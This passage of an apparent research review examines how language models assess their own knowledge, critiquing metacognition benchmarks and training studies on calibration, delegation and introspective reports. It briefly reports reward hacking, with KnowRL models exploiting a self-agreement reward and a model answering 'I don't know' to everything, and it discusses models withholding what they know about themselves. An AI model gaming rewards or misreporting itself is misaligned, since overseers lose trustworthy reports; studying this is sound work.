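Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's own answer is a separate and rarer skill than assessing one's confidence. But Grok 3's results show that the two games may differ in something other than knowledge. When Grok 3 handed over a short-answer question, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and this often matched its baseline answer. In the Second Chance Game, it changed its short answers no more often than in the control. It could apparently produce the answer it would have given, but did not use that answer to avoid repeating itself.

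GPT-4.1's uneven results also have a simpler explanation than two separate skills. According to the interim report, it tended to be confident when wrong and uncertain when right, and it delegated too rarely. Either problem would lower its score in the Delegate Game even if it could monitor itself well. The three models that passed every check in the Second Chance Game come from one company, so a shared training method may explain their success.

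Ackerman found that every model changed its answers more often when it had been uncertain at baseline. This counts against the idea that even these models anticipate their answers as a person would, because an unsure model should find it harder to work out what it said and so avoid its old answer less reliably. The result is what we would expect if being told "your answer was incorrect" simply makes models abandon answers they were unsure of. The interim report reports the opposite relationship, even for GPT-4.1, so the finding needs checking.

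The Delegate Game also involves some placement, since a model must compare its own chances with its teammate's. Nearly all the models delegated more to a stronger teammate, but some were very reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever did better than the better of two fixed strategies, always answering or always delegating. It gained 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice reasoning questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones.

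### Calibration and knowledge limits in AwarenessBench

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 "cognitive functions", grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Two of the functions measure directly related kinds of self-knowledge, using the same 453 expert-level questions. For "meta-evaluation", a model answers a question and states its confidence, and its score is 1 minus the expected calibration error. For "knowledge boundary", the model answers a question and then says, in a separate conversation, whether it knows how to solve it. Its score is the share of questions for which that yes or no matches whether its answer was correct.

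A model can get a high knowledge-boundary score by knowing only its average accuracy, even if it cannot tell which questions it gets right. A model that is right 10% of the time and always says it does not know scores 90%. If it also states 10% confidence in every answer, it scores 100% on meta-evaluation.

A model could do nearly as well by recognising where a question came from. Of the 453 questions, 198 come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder. Suppose a model gets 80% of the GPQA-Diamond questions right and 10% of the others. If it claims to know every answer in the easier set and none in the harder one, it scores 86%. A fairer measure would average the share of its right answers that it claims to know and the share of its wrong answers that it says it doesn't know. A model that gives the same reply to every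 question would then score 50%.

The real scores suggest that most models made the opposite mistake. A model that always says yes scores exactly its accuracy, and one that always says no scores 100% minus its accuracy, so one of these two replies always earns at least 50%. In the scores that Li and colleagues prepared for a comparison with people, where the knowledge boundary is the only measure of self-awareness, 13 of the 18 models fell below 50%, and Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest at 24%. These 13 models probably claimed to know many answers that they got wrong. The more often a model says yes, the closer its score is to its accuracy, so differences between models that usually say yes mostly reflect how many hard questions they can answer.

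The published scores are consistent with this. Across the 18 models, the knowledge-boundary score correlates at 0.45 with the average of three situational tests, which cover causal reasoning, planning, and recognising whether a text comes from training, testing or ordinary use. The interval is wide, from −0.02 to 0.76, because there are so few models.

Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from general ability. Their main example is a pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, that have nearly the same rating in a popular chatbot ranking but overall awareness scores 24.2 points apart. That figure can't be right, because they also report that all 18 overall scores lie between 45.8 and 66.1, which puts any two models at most 20.3 points apart. Even with a correct figure, a single pair of models would be weak evidence for their claim.

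Two functions fall as the overall score rises. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that self-monitoring and a stable self-image lag behind other abilities, but the scoring of both functions makes that doubtful:

- In "meta-monitoring", a model solves a problem that contains irrelevant facts and then lists the facts it used. Li and colleagues compare the list with the facts that the solution requires, not with those the model actually used. A model that checked an irrelevant fact and honestly reported it would lose marks. They also score only the problems that a model solved, so stronger models may face a harder set.
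- In "self-image", a model answers questions such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is, ten times each. It scores 1 if it always gives the same flavour and 0.1 if it gives ten different ones. The test measures how consistent the answers are, and no fact about the model makes any of them true.

The decline is therefore poor evidence that self-knowledge gets worse as models improve. It is somewhat surprising statistically, because each function counts towards the overall score, which pushes its correlation with that score upwards. But with 18 models, any correlation between −0.47 and 0.47 is compatible with chance.

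Across 18 models, the correlations between the 105 pairs of functions range from −0.70 to 0.91. If all the functions were unrelated, chance would typically produce extremes of about ±0.55 with this many models and pairs, so some of the relations are probably real. But many of the negative correlations involve meta-monitoring, self-image or a questionnaire on which models rate their own metacognition, and none of these three measures checks a model's statements against its actual states or abilities.

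### Whether models act on what they know

Several of these tests score actions, so a model can fail because it lacks self-knowledge or because it doesn't use what it has. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these two causes. The benchmark contains 597 longer tasks and 5,000 questions in eight subject areas, and Wang ran eight experiments on up to 16 models.

In the central experiment, Wang supplied the models' self-knowledge from outside. Each task had two parts that required different skills. Depending on the set-up, a model could attempt a part, use a tool or hold back. Wang counted a confident failure when a model went ahead in a weak area, meaning one where its accuracy was below its own median, and got the answer wrong.

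| Condition | Confident failures in weak areas |
|---|---|
| No information about its record | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and instructions on how to use them | 51.4% |
| A separate program hands over tasks in weak areas | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no measurable difference, so missing information can't be the only reason they went ahead where they were weak. But without instructions, a model may have had no way to tell how low a score should make it hold back, and adding instructions helped a little. In Kim and Moon's study, a record of marked answers changed models' forecasts of their own accuracy. Such information may therefore change a model's predictions about itself more readily than its behavior.

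The large drop in the last condition is weak evidence about the models, because a part that the program hands over can't count as a confident failure. The model would have failed 61.3% of the tasks handed over, which is close to the 60% failure rate in weak areas. A rule that hands over whole subjects without judging individual tasks would be expected to produce this result. The rule is still useful in practice, raising the overall success rate from 37% to 48% when Wang assumed a helper that was right only half the time.

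Wang also found that a measure called the MIRROR gap did not predict confident failures once accuracy was taken into account (partial correlation −0.044), and concludes that knowing and acting are dissociated. The result can't support this conclusion, because the gap doesn't measure confidence. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely, and it doesn't use the size of the bets. An absolute difference is positive whichever accuracy is higher, so the gap's positive value in every model isn't evidence of overconfidence, as Wang claims.

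A second measure, the Knowing-Doing Index, has a worse problem. It equals the gap minus the share of parts in weak areas that did not end in a confident failure. Thirteen of the 16 models had negative values, which Wang interprets as a sign that a model knows better than it acts. But a model with no gap and no confident failures would score 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible value.

Two other experiments in the benchmark are more relevant to whether one kind of self-knowledge contributes to another. In the larger version of the first, the models predicted their success on 112 tasks that each combined two subjects. Every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%. In the second, Wang tested whether 11 models were less confident on tasks that implicitly required a skill they were bad at. The average correlations between confidence and accuracy in the hidden skill were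 only 0.02 to 0.18. Wang averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so even pure noise would have given results above zero. The models may not have known their weaknesses, or may not have noticed which skill a task required.

### Model profiles that change with the subject

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which supplied the weak correlation between withdrawing wrong answers and answering without help, also shows how models' self-monitoring varies by subject. It has 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. After an answer in the first five areas, a model chooses to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli scores the difference between two rates:

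share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

A model that withdraws everything scores zero, as does one that withdraws nothing.

Cacioli sorted the 20 models into three profiles. Models with blanket confidence keep at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Only DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal, withdrawing 91–99% of its answers although nearly all of them were right. Selective models withdraw wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones. Only eight models kept the same profile in all six areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.3 points on the learning task and 93.0 on a task about comparing numbers.

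The gap between Sonnet's two scores is weak evidence that self-monitoring depends on the subject, because the higher score rests on only two mistakes. Sonnet got 86 of the 88 number questions right, and its score of 93.0 is consistent with withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, it would have scored 43.0. With two withdrawals out of two, the 95% interval for its true rate of withdrawing wrong answers runs from 16% to 100%. GLM-5's scores have the same problem. They rose from 0 on one task to 59.1 on social reasoning, where it made only five mistakes, so keeping or withdrawing each wrong answer changed the score by 20 points.

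The profiles also depend on the choice of thresholds, since moving them by 5 percentage points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Cacioli gave each item to each model only once and acknowledges that the count of stable profiles may partly reflect noise.

Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely scores on the parts of a test vary together, was 0.54 across the six areas. This implies an average correlation of about 0.16 between pairs of areas. Cacioli considers the modest value consistent with theory, because self-monitoring in people is partly domain-specific. But unreliable scores would also produce a low alpha. If each area had a reliability of 0.5, the true average correlation would be about 0.33.

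General ability does not seem to explain the scores. Cacioli describes the rankings by accuracy and by self-monitoring as largely inverted. That fits GLM-5, which ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 13th for accuracy and second for self-monitoring. But across all the models, the two measures are roughly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16.

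### A 47-point gap and the reliability of differences

A claim of dissociation rests on the difference between two scores, and a difference is usually less reliable than the scores themselves. If two tests are equally variable, with reliabilities r(xx) and r(yy) and a correlation of r(xy), the reliability of the difference is

(½(r(xx) + r(yy)) − r(xy)) / (1 − r(xy)).

If two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.7 and their scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Measurement error would then account for 60% of the variation in that difference between models.

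*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) illustrates how hard such differences are to interpret. Oliveira gave an exploratory test of five tasks to eight models and, in a shorter form, to 69 people. The main result is a 47-point gap between two of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores. The model scored 88, the highest of the eight, for matching its confidence to its accuracy over 24 questions, but 41, the lowest, on 12 factual questions that test whether confidence varies with difficulty.

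The two numbers are not on the same scale. The score of 88 comes from a correlation r between confidence and accuracy, converted by (r + 1)/2 × 100, so a model whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy gets 50. The score also depends on the type of correlation. With rank correlations, Flash would score 78 and GLM-5 would fall from 78 to 56. The interval for Flash's rank correlation, 0.14 to 0.80, corresponds to scores from 57 to 90.

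Flash's score of 41 is calculated from its Brier loss, with up to 30 points then subtracted as penalties for confidence that hardly varies. Flash stated 100% confidence on 11 of the 12 questions and 95% on the other. The marking program counted four of Flash's answers as wrong, but two were right. It rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key gave the name as Hastings Ismay. By the published formula, Flash's score before penalties is about 67, and correcting the two marks raises it to 83. The correction reduces the 47-point gap to 31 points, and removing the penalties as well reduces it to 5.

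Flash's confidence on the 12 questions was still nearly useless for finding its errors. A system that asked for human review whenever confidence fell below 80% would have caught none of them. It is much less clear whether Flash has one ability and lacks another, because the two tasks differ in their questions, confidence scales and scoring.

Oliveira reports that none of the five tasks met the reliability standard set before the data from people came in. That standard required 90% agreement and a value of at least 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. Four tasks had an alpha of 0.13 or less. The fifth, on which Flash did badly, had an alpha of 0.66 but only 83% agreement. These figures come from people's responses, whereas a program marked the models' answers, so they don't show how much error the models' scores contain. The program marks the same answer the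 same way every time, but it can be consistently wrong, as the two names show.

### What the correlations support

Cacioli reports the correlation of 0.17 in the table below. The other three follow from the scores that the studies published for each model.

| Study | Scores compared | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Knowledge boundary, and the average of calibration and two other metacognitive functions | 18 | 0.15 | −0.34 to 0.58 |
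| Cacioli | Withdrawing wrong answers, and answering without help | 20 | 0.17 | −0.29 to 0.57 |
| Wang | Error in predicting results on combined tasks, and confident failures | 15 | 0.25 | −0.31 to 0.67 |
| Oliveira | Matching confidence to accuracy, and varying confidence with difficulty | 8 | −0.52 | −0.90 to 0.29 |

All four intervals include zero, and the first three also include 0.5. If each score had a reliability of 0.5, the three positive correlations would correspond to true values between 0.3 and 0.5. Cacioli calculates that a study of 20 models has a 25% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and a 62% chance of detecting one of 0.5.

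The positive correlations are small, even though the models in the first three studies range from small or old ones to some of the strongest of their time. None of these correlations controls for general ability, so any strong effect of ability on both scores would have raised them. The low values therefore don't support the idea that a model's result on one such test is a good guide to its result on another. They may be low because the capacities are separate or because the tests are noisy, and these data don't show which.

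Only the comparison from Li and colleagues covers anything like two of the four kinds, and its knowledge-boundary score is about single questions rather than kinds of task. The other three compare different ways a model can judge or act on its own answers. They provide evidence about whether that kind of self-knowledge is one capacity, but not about how it relates to placement, knowledge of weaknesses or introspective report.

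## Whether training one kind improves another

A training experiment compares a model with an earlier copy of itself, so differences in size or developer cannot explain the result, though they can explain why scores correlate across models. A gain on a second task can still come from greater caution alone, and a model that doesn't improve may only have failed to learn the form of reply that the second task requires.

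### Stating confidence and comparing questions

In the most complete test of this kind, Steyvers and colleagues trained three versions each of GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-70B: one to state its confidence in an answer, one to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and one to do both. The training questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA).

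The training targets came from the models' own behaviour. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1. If six of the ten answers agreed, the question had a consistency of 0.6. Because models are often consistently wrong, the researchers replaced each consistency value with the model's accuracy on all the questions that shared it. For example, if a model answered questions with a consistency of 0.8 correctly only 35% of the time, it learned to state about 35% for them. The researchers added a small random amount to each target to keep the model from memorising a handful of values. For the comparisons, the right choice was the question with the higher consistency.

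The models therefore learned to report their consistency, one of the two signals Yax and colleagues found in trained confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues left out the conversion to accuracy, the AUC hardly changed, but the calibration error was 0.27 higher. The models could learn from consistency which answers deserved more confidence, but they needed the conversion to get their overall level of confidence right.

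Training on a task improved confidence estimates on that task. After training on school mathematics, GPT-4.1 mini's AUC on new problems rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while its accuracy stayed at 21%. The fall in ECE looks larger than it would on ordinary problems because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed. This roughly halved accuracy on the set, but the untrained model remained highly confident on the remaining questions.

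The table gives the AUC of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence after training on all three subjects together. The last three tests cover subjects that this training did not include: common misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Test | Untrained | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
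| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved on all three unfamiliar subjects, but calibration did not. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right about 80% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The model had trained on questions it mostly got wrong, so it may have learned a general level of confidence that was too low for an easier test.

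### What failed to transfer

On the unfamiliar subjects, training on comparisons changed the AUC of stated confidence by −0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.01). Training on stated confidence changed the comparison score, AUCc, by −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01). AUCc is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the question with the higher consistency. On the same subjects, training directly on each task had raised the score for stated confidence by 0.05 and the score for comparisons by 0.07. Both intervals lie below these gains, which excludes a full transfer from one task to the other.

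These tests were demanding because they changed the task and the subject at once. On familiar subjects, GPT-4.1 mini showed signs of a small transfer. Comparison training raised the AUC of its stated confidence by an average of 0.04, about a quarter of the gain from direct training. Confidence training raised AUCc by 0.02, about a fifth of the gain from direct training. Llama showed no such pattern, and comparison training slightly lowered its average AUC on the familiar subjects.

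The reply format could hide some transfer from comparisons to stated confidence. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini mostly wrote a few high values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and comparison training gave it no practice at using others. Its calibration on the familiar subjects stayed about as bad as before. When a model writes the same number for two answers, the pair counts as half correct in the AUC, however well the model could distinguish them internally. For example, if it would order 80% of pairs correctly but ties on half of them, its AUC is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

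That explanation does not work in the other direction, since a model can easily write "Q1" or "Q2". Yet the version trained to state confidence had information that it failed to use when comparing questions. When it rated MMLU-Pro questions one at a time, it gave the right answer higher confidence in 67% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. When it had to choose between two questions directly, it chose the one it got right in only 54% of such pairs. The two percentages come from different sets of pairs, but the comparison pairs should have been easier, because the researchers excluded those with equal consistency. Asking this model for two separate ratings and comparing the numbers would work better than asking it to choose directly.

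Timing may be part of the reason. In the confidence task, the model writes its answer first and then its confidence. In the comparison task, it chooses between two questions before answering either. The experiment therefore also compares a retrospective judgement with a prospective one, and people draw on different information for the two. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the tasks as distinct routines. Their results support this, but distinct routines could still draw on the same information.

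### Joint training and a shared signal

Training on both tasks gave better results than training on either alone. On the unfamiliar subjects, it raised the AUC of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence by 0.03 and lowered its ECE by 0.04, compared with confidence training alone. The model's AUCc was 0.73, up from 0.67 with comparison training alone. About two-thirds of the AUCc gain came from the legal questions, where the score rose from 0.58 to 0.71.

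Llama's stated confidence improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons were worse after joint training than after comparison training alone (AUCc 0.66 versus 0.69, difference −0.03, interval −0.04 to −0.02). The jointly trained model still scored well above the untrained model's 0.57.

The models may already have had a common signal of uncertainty, which joint training connected to both kinds of reply. Or joint training may have created that signal, because using a single estimate for both tasks is an efficient way to learn them together. Steyvers and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, writing that joint training pushes a model towards partly shared representations. But they did not examine the models' activations, and they leave open whether such training improves how information is shared or only how it is expressed.

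The gains might not involve a shared signal. If the joint training simply combined the two sets of examples, it used about twice as many as either set alone. All of them came from the same questions and the same consistency values, so the extra examples could have strengthened two separate routines. Llama's result also counts somewhat against a ready-made common signal, since practice at using that signal in a second way should not have made the first use worse. However, differences in training could explain Llama's result. GPT-4.1 mini went through its examples ten times and Llama only five, on a different company's service and with different settings.

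Further training could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could take a jointly trained model, train it only to compare medical questions, and then test its stated confidence on medicine. That confidence should become more accurate if both replies depend on one signal, but not if the model has two separate routines. Running the same test on a model without joint training would show whether the connection existed beforehand.

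### Training models to report on themselves

Training can also improve introspective reports. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after using 5,000 example choices by 100 imaginary people to teach them to choose according to random attribute weights. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in ceiling height and four other attributes. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices revealed.

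The researchers then gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the people as examples of good reports. The correlations for the other 50 rose to 0.74 and 0.75. To see whether the examples also helped with preferences that nobody had trained into the models, they introduced 100 new people and let the models guess what each would choose. The correlations for these choices also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

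The training did transfer, but only to a similar task, in which the models answered the same question about the same kind of decision. Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer that question, for instance by giving a negative weight to an attribute that counts against an option instead of reporting only how much it matters. Common sense could also help with the new people, but not with random weights. A model that has learned that most shoppers like low prices can choose the cheaper cereal and report that price matters without using information about the process behind its choice. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, and they tested only reports about weighing attributes.

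Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three more technical kinds of report:

- describing what kind of text activates a given feature, a direction in the model's activations
- predicting how the model's output would change if an experimenter replaced some of its activations
- predicting how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "The answer is B"

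For each kind, the researchers worked out the correct reports by experimenting on an unchanged copy of the model, so the trained model was describing itself as it was before training. On the hint task, the hint decided the answer in about two-thirds of the test questions, but an untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. After training, its predictions were exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same facts about Qwen. When the roles were reversed, Llama predicted its own results better than Qwen did.

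Qwen could have this advantage without inspecting its own workings. To predict its answer without the hint, a model can ignore the hint and answer the question, which works best when it is predicting itself. The results on features also suggest that how similar two models are matters more than whether they are the same model. Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations are less similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, did worse on most measures.

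After Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe single features, it also got better at describing whole activation patterns and the differences between two patterns. They scored a description by how well it predicted where a pattern would be active. For whole patterns, the trained model scored 50 out of 100, compared with 39 for a method that copied the description of the most similar training feature. Llama without this training had already reached 43 with the best of five attempts, so training added only a little. For differences between two patterns, training raised the score from 21 to 32.

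None of this shows that learning one kind of report helps with another. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access holds across tasks, but they trained a separate version of the model for each task. They did not test whether a model that had learned to describe features was better at predicting the effect of a hint.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to teach models their limits without an answer key. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B made up tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority, so a task with six votes for "feasible" and two for "infeasible" earned 0.75. A model that misjudges a task the same way all eight times therefore earns the full reward. The models learned to exploit the reward by inventing tasks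 that were too simple or too complicated, so the researchers added filters to remove such tasks.

Over 30 rounds, Llama's score on a test of agreement with its own earlier judgements rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen's rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. The paper reports these as gains of up to 28% relative to the starting score. The test is close to what the training rewarded. The published settings list a temperature of zero for the eight judgements. At that temperature a model always picks its most likely token, so the eight judgements should have been almost identical and the reward almost constant. Either the listed temperature is wrong or the reward carried very little information.

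A second test, SelfAware, used questions from outside the training data, half of them unanswerable. Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. If these scores measure how well the models identified unanswerable questions, a model could get 66.7% by calling every question unanswerable. Recognising an unanswerable question also mostly requires knowledge of the question, not of oneself. The same is true of some training tasks. Llama's example of an infeasible task was to identify the definitive cause of a mass extinction 250 million years ago, which nobody can do. Qwen's was to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which a model may refuse to do even though it could.

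### Wider gains from "Do you know the answer?"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, report the widest transfer within one kind of self-knowledge. In separate conversations, a model answered a trivia question and said yes or no to whether it knew the answer. The main score was

d′ = z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes"),

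where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A model that says yes for 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. One that says yes equally often for both has a d′ of zero.

The training used an evolution strategy. The researchers made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the better copies. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another for a yes-or-no self-assessment that matched whether the answer was right. When the researchers rewarded only accurate self-assessment, a model learned to answer every trivia question with "I don't know", which made its self-assessment easy.

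After training, Qwen2.5-3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered far more questions correctly. Four other small models improved by similar amounts. Park and colleagues then tested the trained models on new material. The table shows d′ for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was trained to assess itself only on English trivia.

| Test | Without this training | With it |
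|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FreebaseQA, another set of factual questions | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Questions in Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Invented facts | 0.20 | 0.65 |

In the most interesting case, Park and colleagues taught the model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Other models had no information about which half this one had learned, so shared difficulty can't easily explain the result. Park and colleagues argue that the result also rules out judging by familiarity, because the events were new to the model. But the teaching had made half of the questions familiar, so the model could have recognised them without checking whether it remembered the answers.

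The gains also extended to a form of reply that the training had not used. The researchers asked the trivia questions again and let the model write "I don't know" instead of an answer. After training, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly or admitted not knowing on 78% of the questions, up from 60%. This share depends on self-knowledge but also on how much the model knows and how readily it abstains, and the training had also made this model better at trivia.

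How a model is trained seems to affect how far its gains spread. Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with a common form of reinforcement learning. Its d′ reached 0.87, not far below the 1.02 from the evolution strategy, but its score with the "I don't know" option rose only from 60% to 65%. If transfer between the same two tasks depends on the training method, poor transfer alone cannot show that the tasks need separate capacities. The gains in the experiments on confidence and comparison might also have transferred with a different method.

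Improving one use of self-knowledge can even worsen another. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, which teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, to a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model improved greatly on R-Tuning's own measure, but its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so it answered yes more often for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. Training for calibration did no such harm, but it helped only modestly. In Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the ECE from 73% to 2% but raised the AUC only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the evolution strategy.

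Park and colleagues also looked for the part of the model responsible for the gains. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes produced about three-quarters of the improvement in d′. They suggest this may point to a specialised subnetwork for metacognition, but it is weak evidence for one because some concentration is to be expected. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest tenth would account for 44% of their total squared size wherever they were in the network.

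### Transfer between the four kinds

All these experiments tested transfer within one kind of self-knowledge, or something close to it, as did two others. Yang and colleagues trained models on when to delegate, and the training carried over from mathematics to programming. Kim and Moon trained models on visual tasks, and the models learned their overall accuracy but not which new tasks they would find hard. Transfer between kinds would be fairly easy to test directly with open-weight models. Researchers could run concept injection on the models that Park and colleagues trained and on the untrained originals, and check whether models that judge their own answers better also detect injected thoughts better.

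Such a test would need a control model given the same amount of training on something else. When Park and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its d′ barely moved, from 0.20 to 0.24, so training in general does not seem to improve a model's judgement of its own answers. Introspective reports may be different, since Macar and colleagues studied a model that became able to detect injections through training to favour the better of two replies. Without a control, an improvement in detecting injections could therefore be mistaken for transfer from another kind of self-knowledge, when almost any training of that sort would have produced it.

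## What a divided capacity means for honesty training

A model can give a false report about itself either because it lacks usable information about the fact (a failure of access) or because it has the information but does not state it (a failure of disclosure).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Such scattered answers suggest that no date had a much higher probability than the others, so the model's output probabilities contained a sign that it didn't know. The model may have given false replies because it could not use that sign when deciding whether to reply, or because training had taught it that giving a date is rewarded more than admitting ignorance.

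Suppose a model detects 60% of its mistakes and admits half of those, so it admits 30% of all its mistakes. Training it to admit every mistake it detects would raise that to 60%, but it would have to get better at detecting mistakes to admit the rest. A second model might detect all its mistakes and also admit 30%. Users would see the same rate of admissions from both models, but the same training could raise the second model's rate to 100%.

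### An argument for trusting one kind at a time

If self-knowledge consists of several capacities, success in training one of them may say little about the others. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's reports about itself are reliably true only if it has access to the facts it reports.
2. Access differs between the four kinds of self-knowledge.
3. Training on one kind does little to improve access for the others.
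4. Good results on one kind therefore justify trust in reports of that kind only.

Reliable reports need access if "reliable" means that the report would change if the fact did. A model trained to say that it is bad at geometry may be right, but it will keep saying so after an update makes it good at geometry. Honesty requires less than reliability, because a model without access can still honestly say that it can't tell. But to say this only when it is true, the model has to know where its access ends, which is also a kind of self-knowledge.

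There is good evidence that models have uneven access to facts about themselves. Different questions about a model call for different information. Output consistency helps a model judge its own answer, except when it is consistently wrong, but consistency alone doesn't indicate how well a rival model will do. The argument holds even if the four kinds of self-knowledge are correlated. Showing that they are uncorrelated would be much harder with the small numbers of models tested so far.

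The weakest premise is that training transfers little. The experiments described above, including that of Steyvers and colleagues, tested transfer only within one kind of self-knowledge or close to it. The evidence therefore supports only the more cautious premise that nobody has yet shown transfer between kinds.

The conclusion also needs adjusting because a modest correlation is still informative. If two scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.17, a model two standard deviations above average on one has a 63% chance of being above average on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 88%. Good results on one kind of self-knowledge can therefore raise a developer's expectations for another, but the other still needs its own test. The conclusion is too optimistic in one respect, because a model may be well calibrated on the questions it trained on and badly calibrated on others.

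### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

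Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.7. If the model's stated confidence is 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A stated confidence of 0.7 gives the lowest possible average, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For a true chance p and stated confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p.

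With the penalty alone, a model could avoid being penalized by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The point for a right answer removes this incentive. A model that states its true chance p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this result and show that it fails for the logarithmic penalty, another common way to reward accurate probabilities. Under that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

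The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table shows the results on new questions of this kind and the average over six other tests, from trivia to mathematics.

| Reward in training | ECE, same kind of question | AUC, same kind | ECE, other tests | AUC, other tests |
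|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence penalty barely affected accuracy, which was 62.1% with it and 63.0% without. Discrimination carried over almost fully to the other tests, but calibration carried over only partly. On those tests, the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

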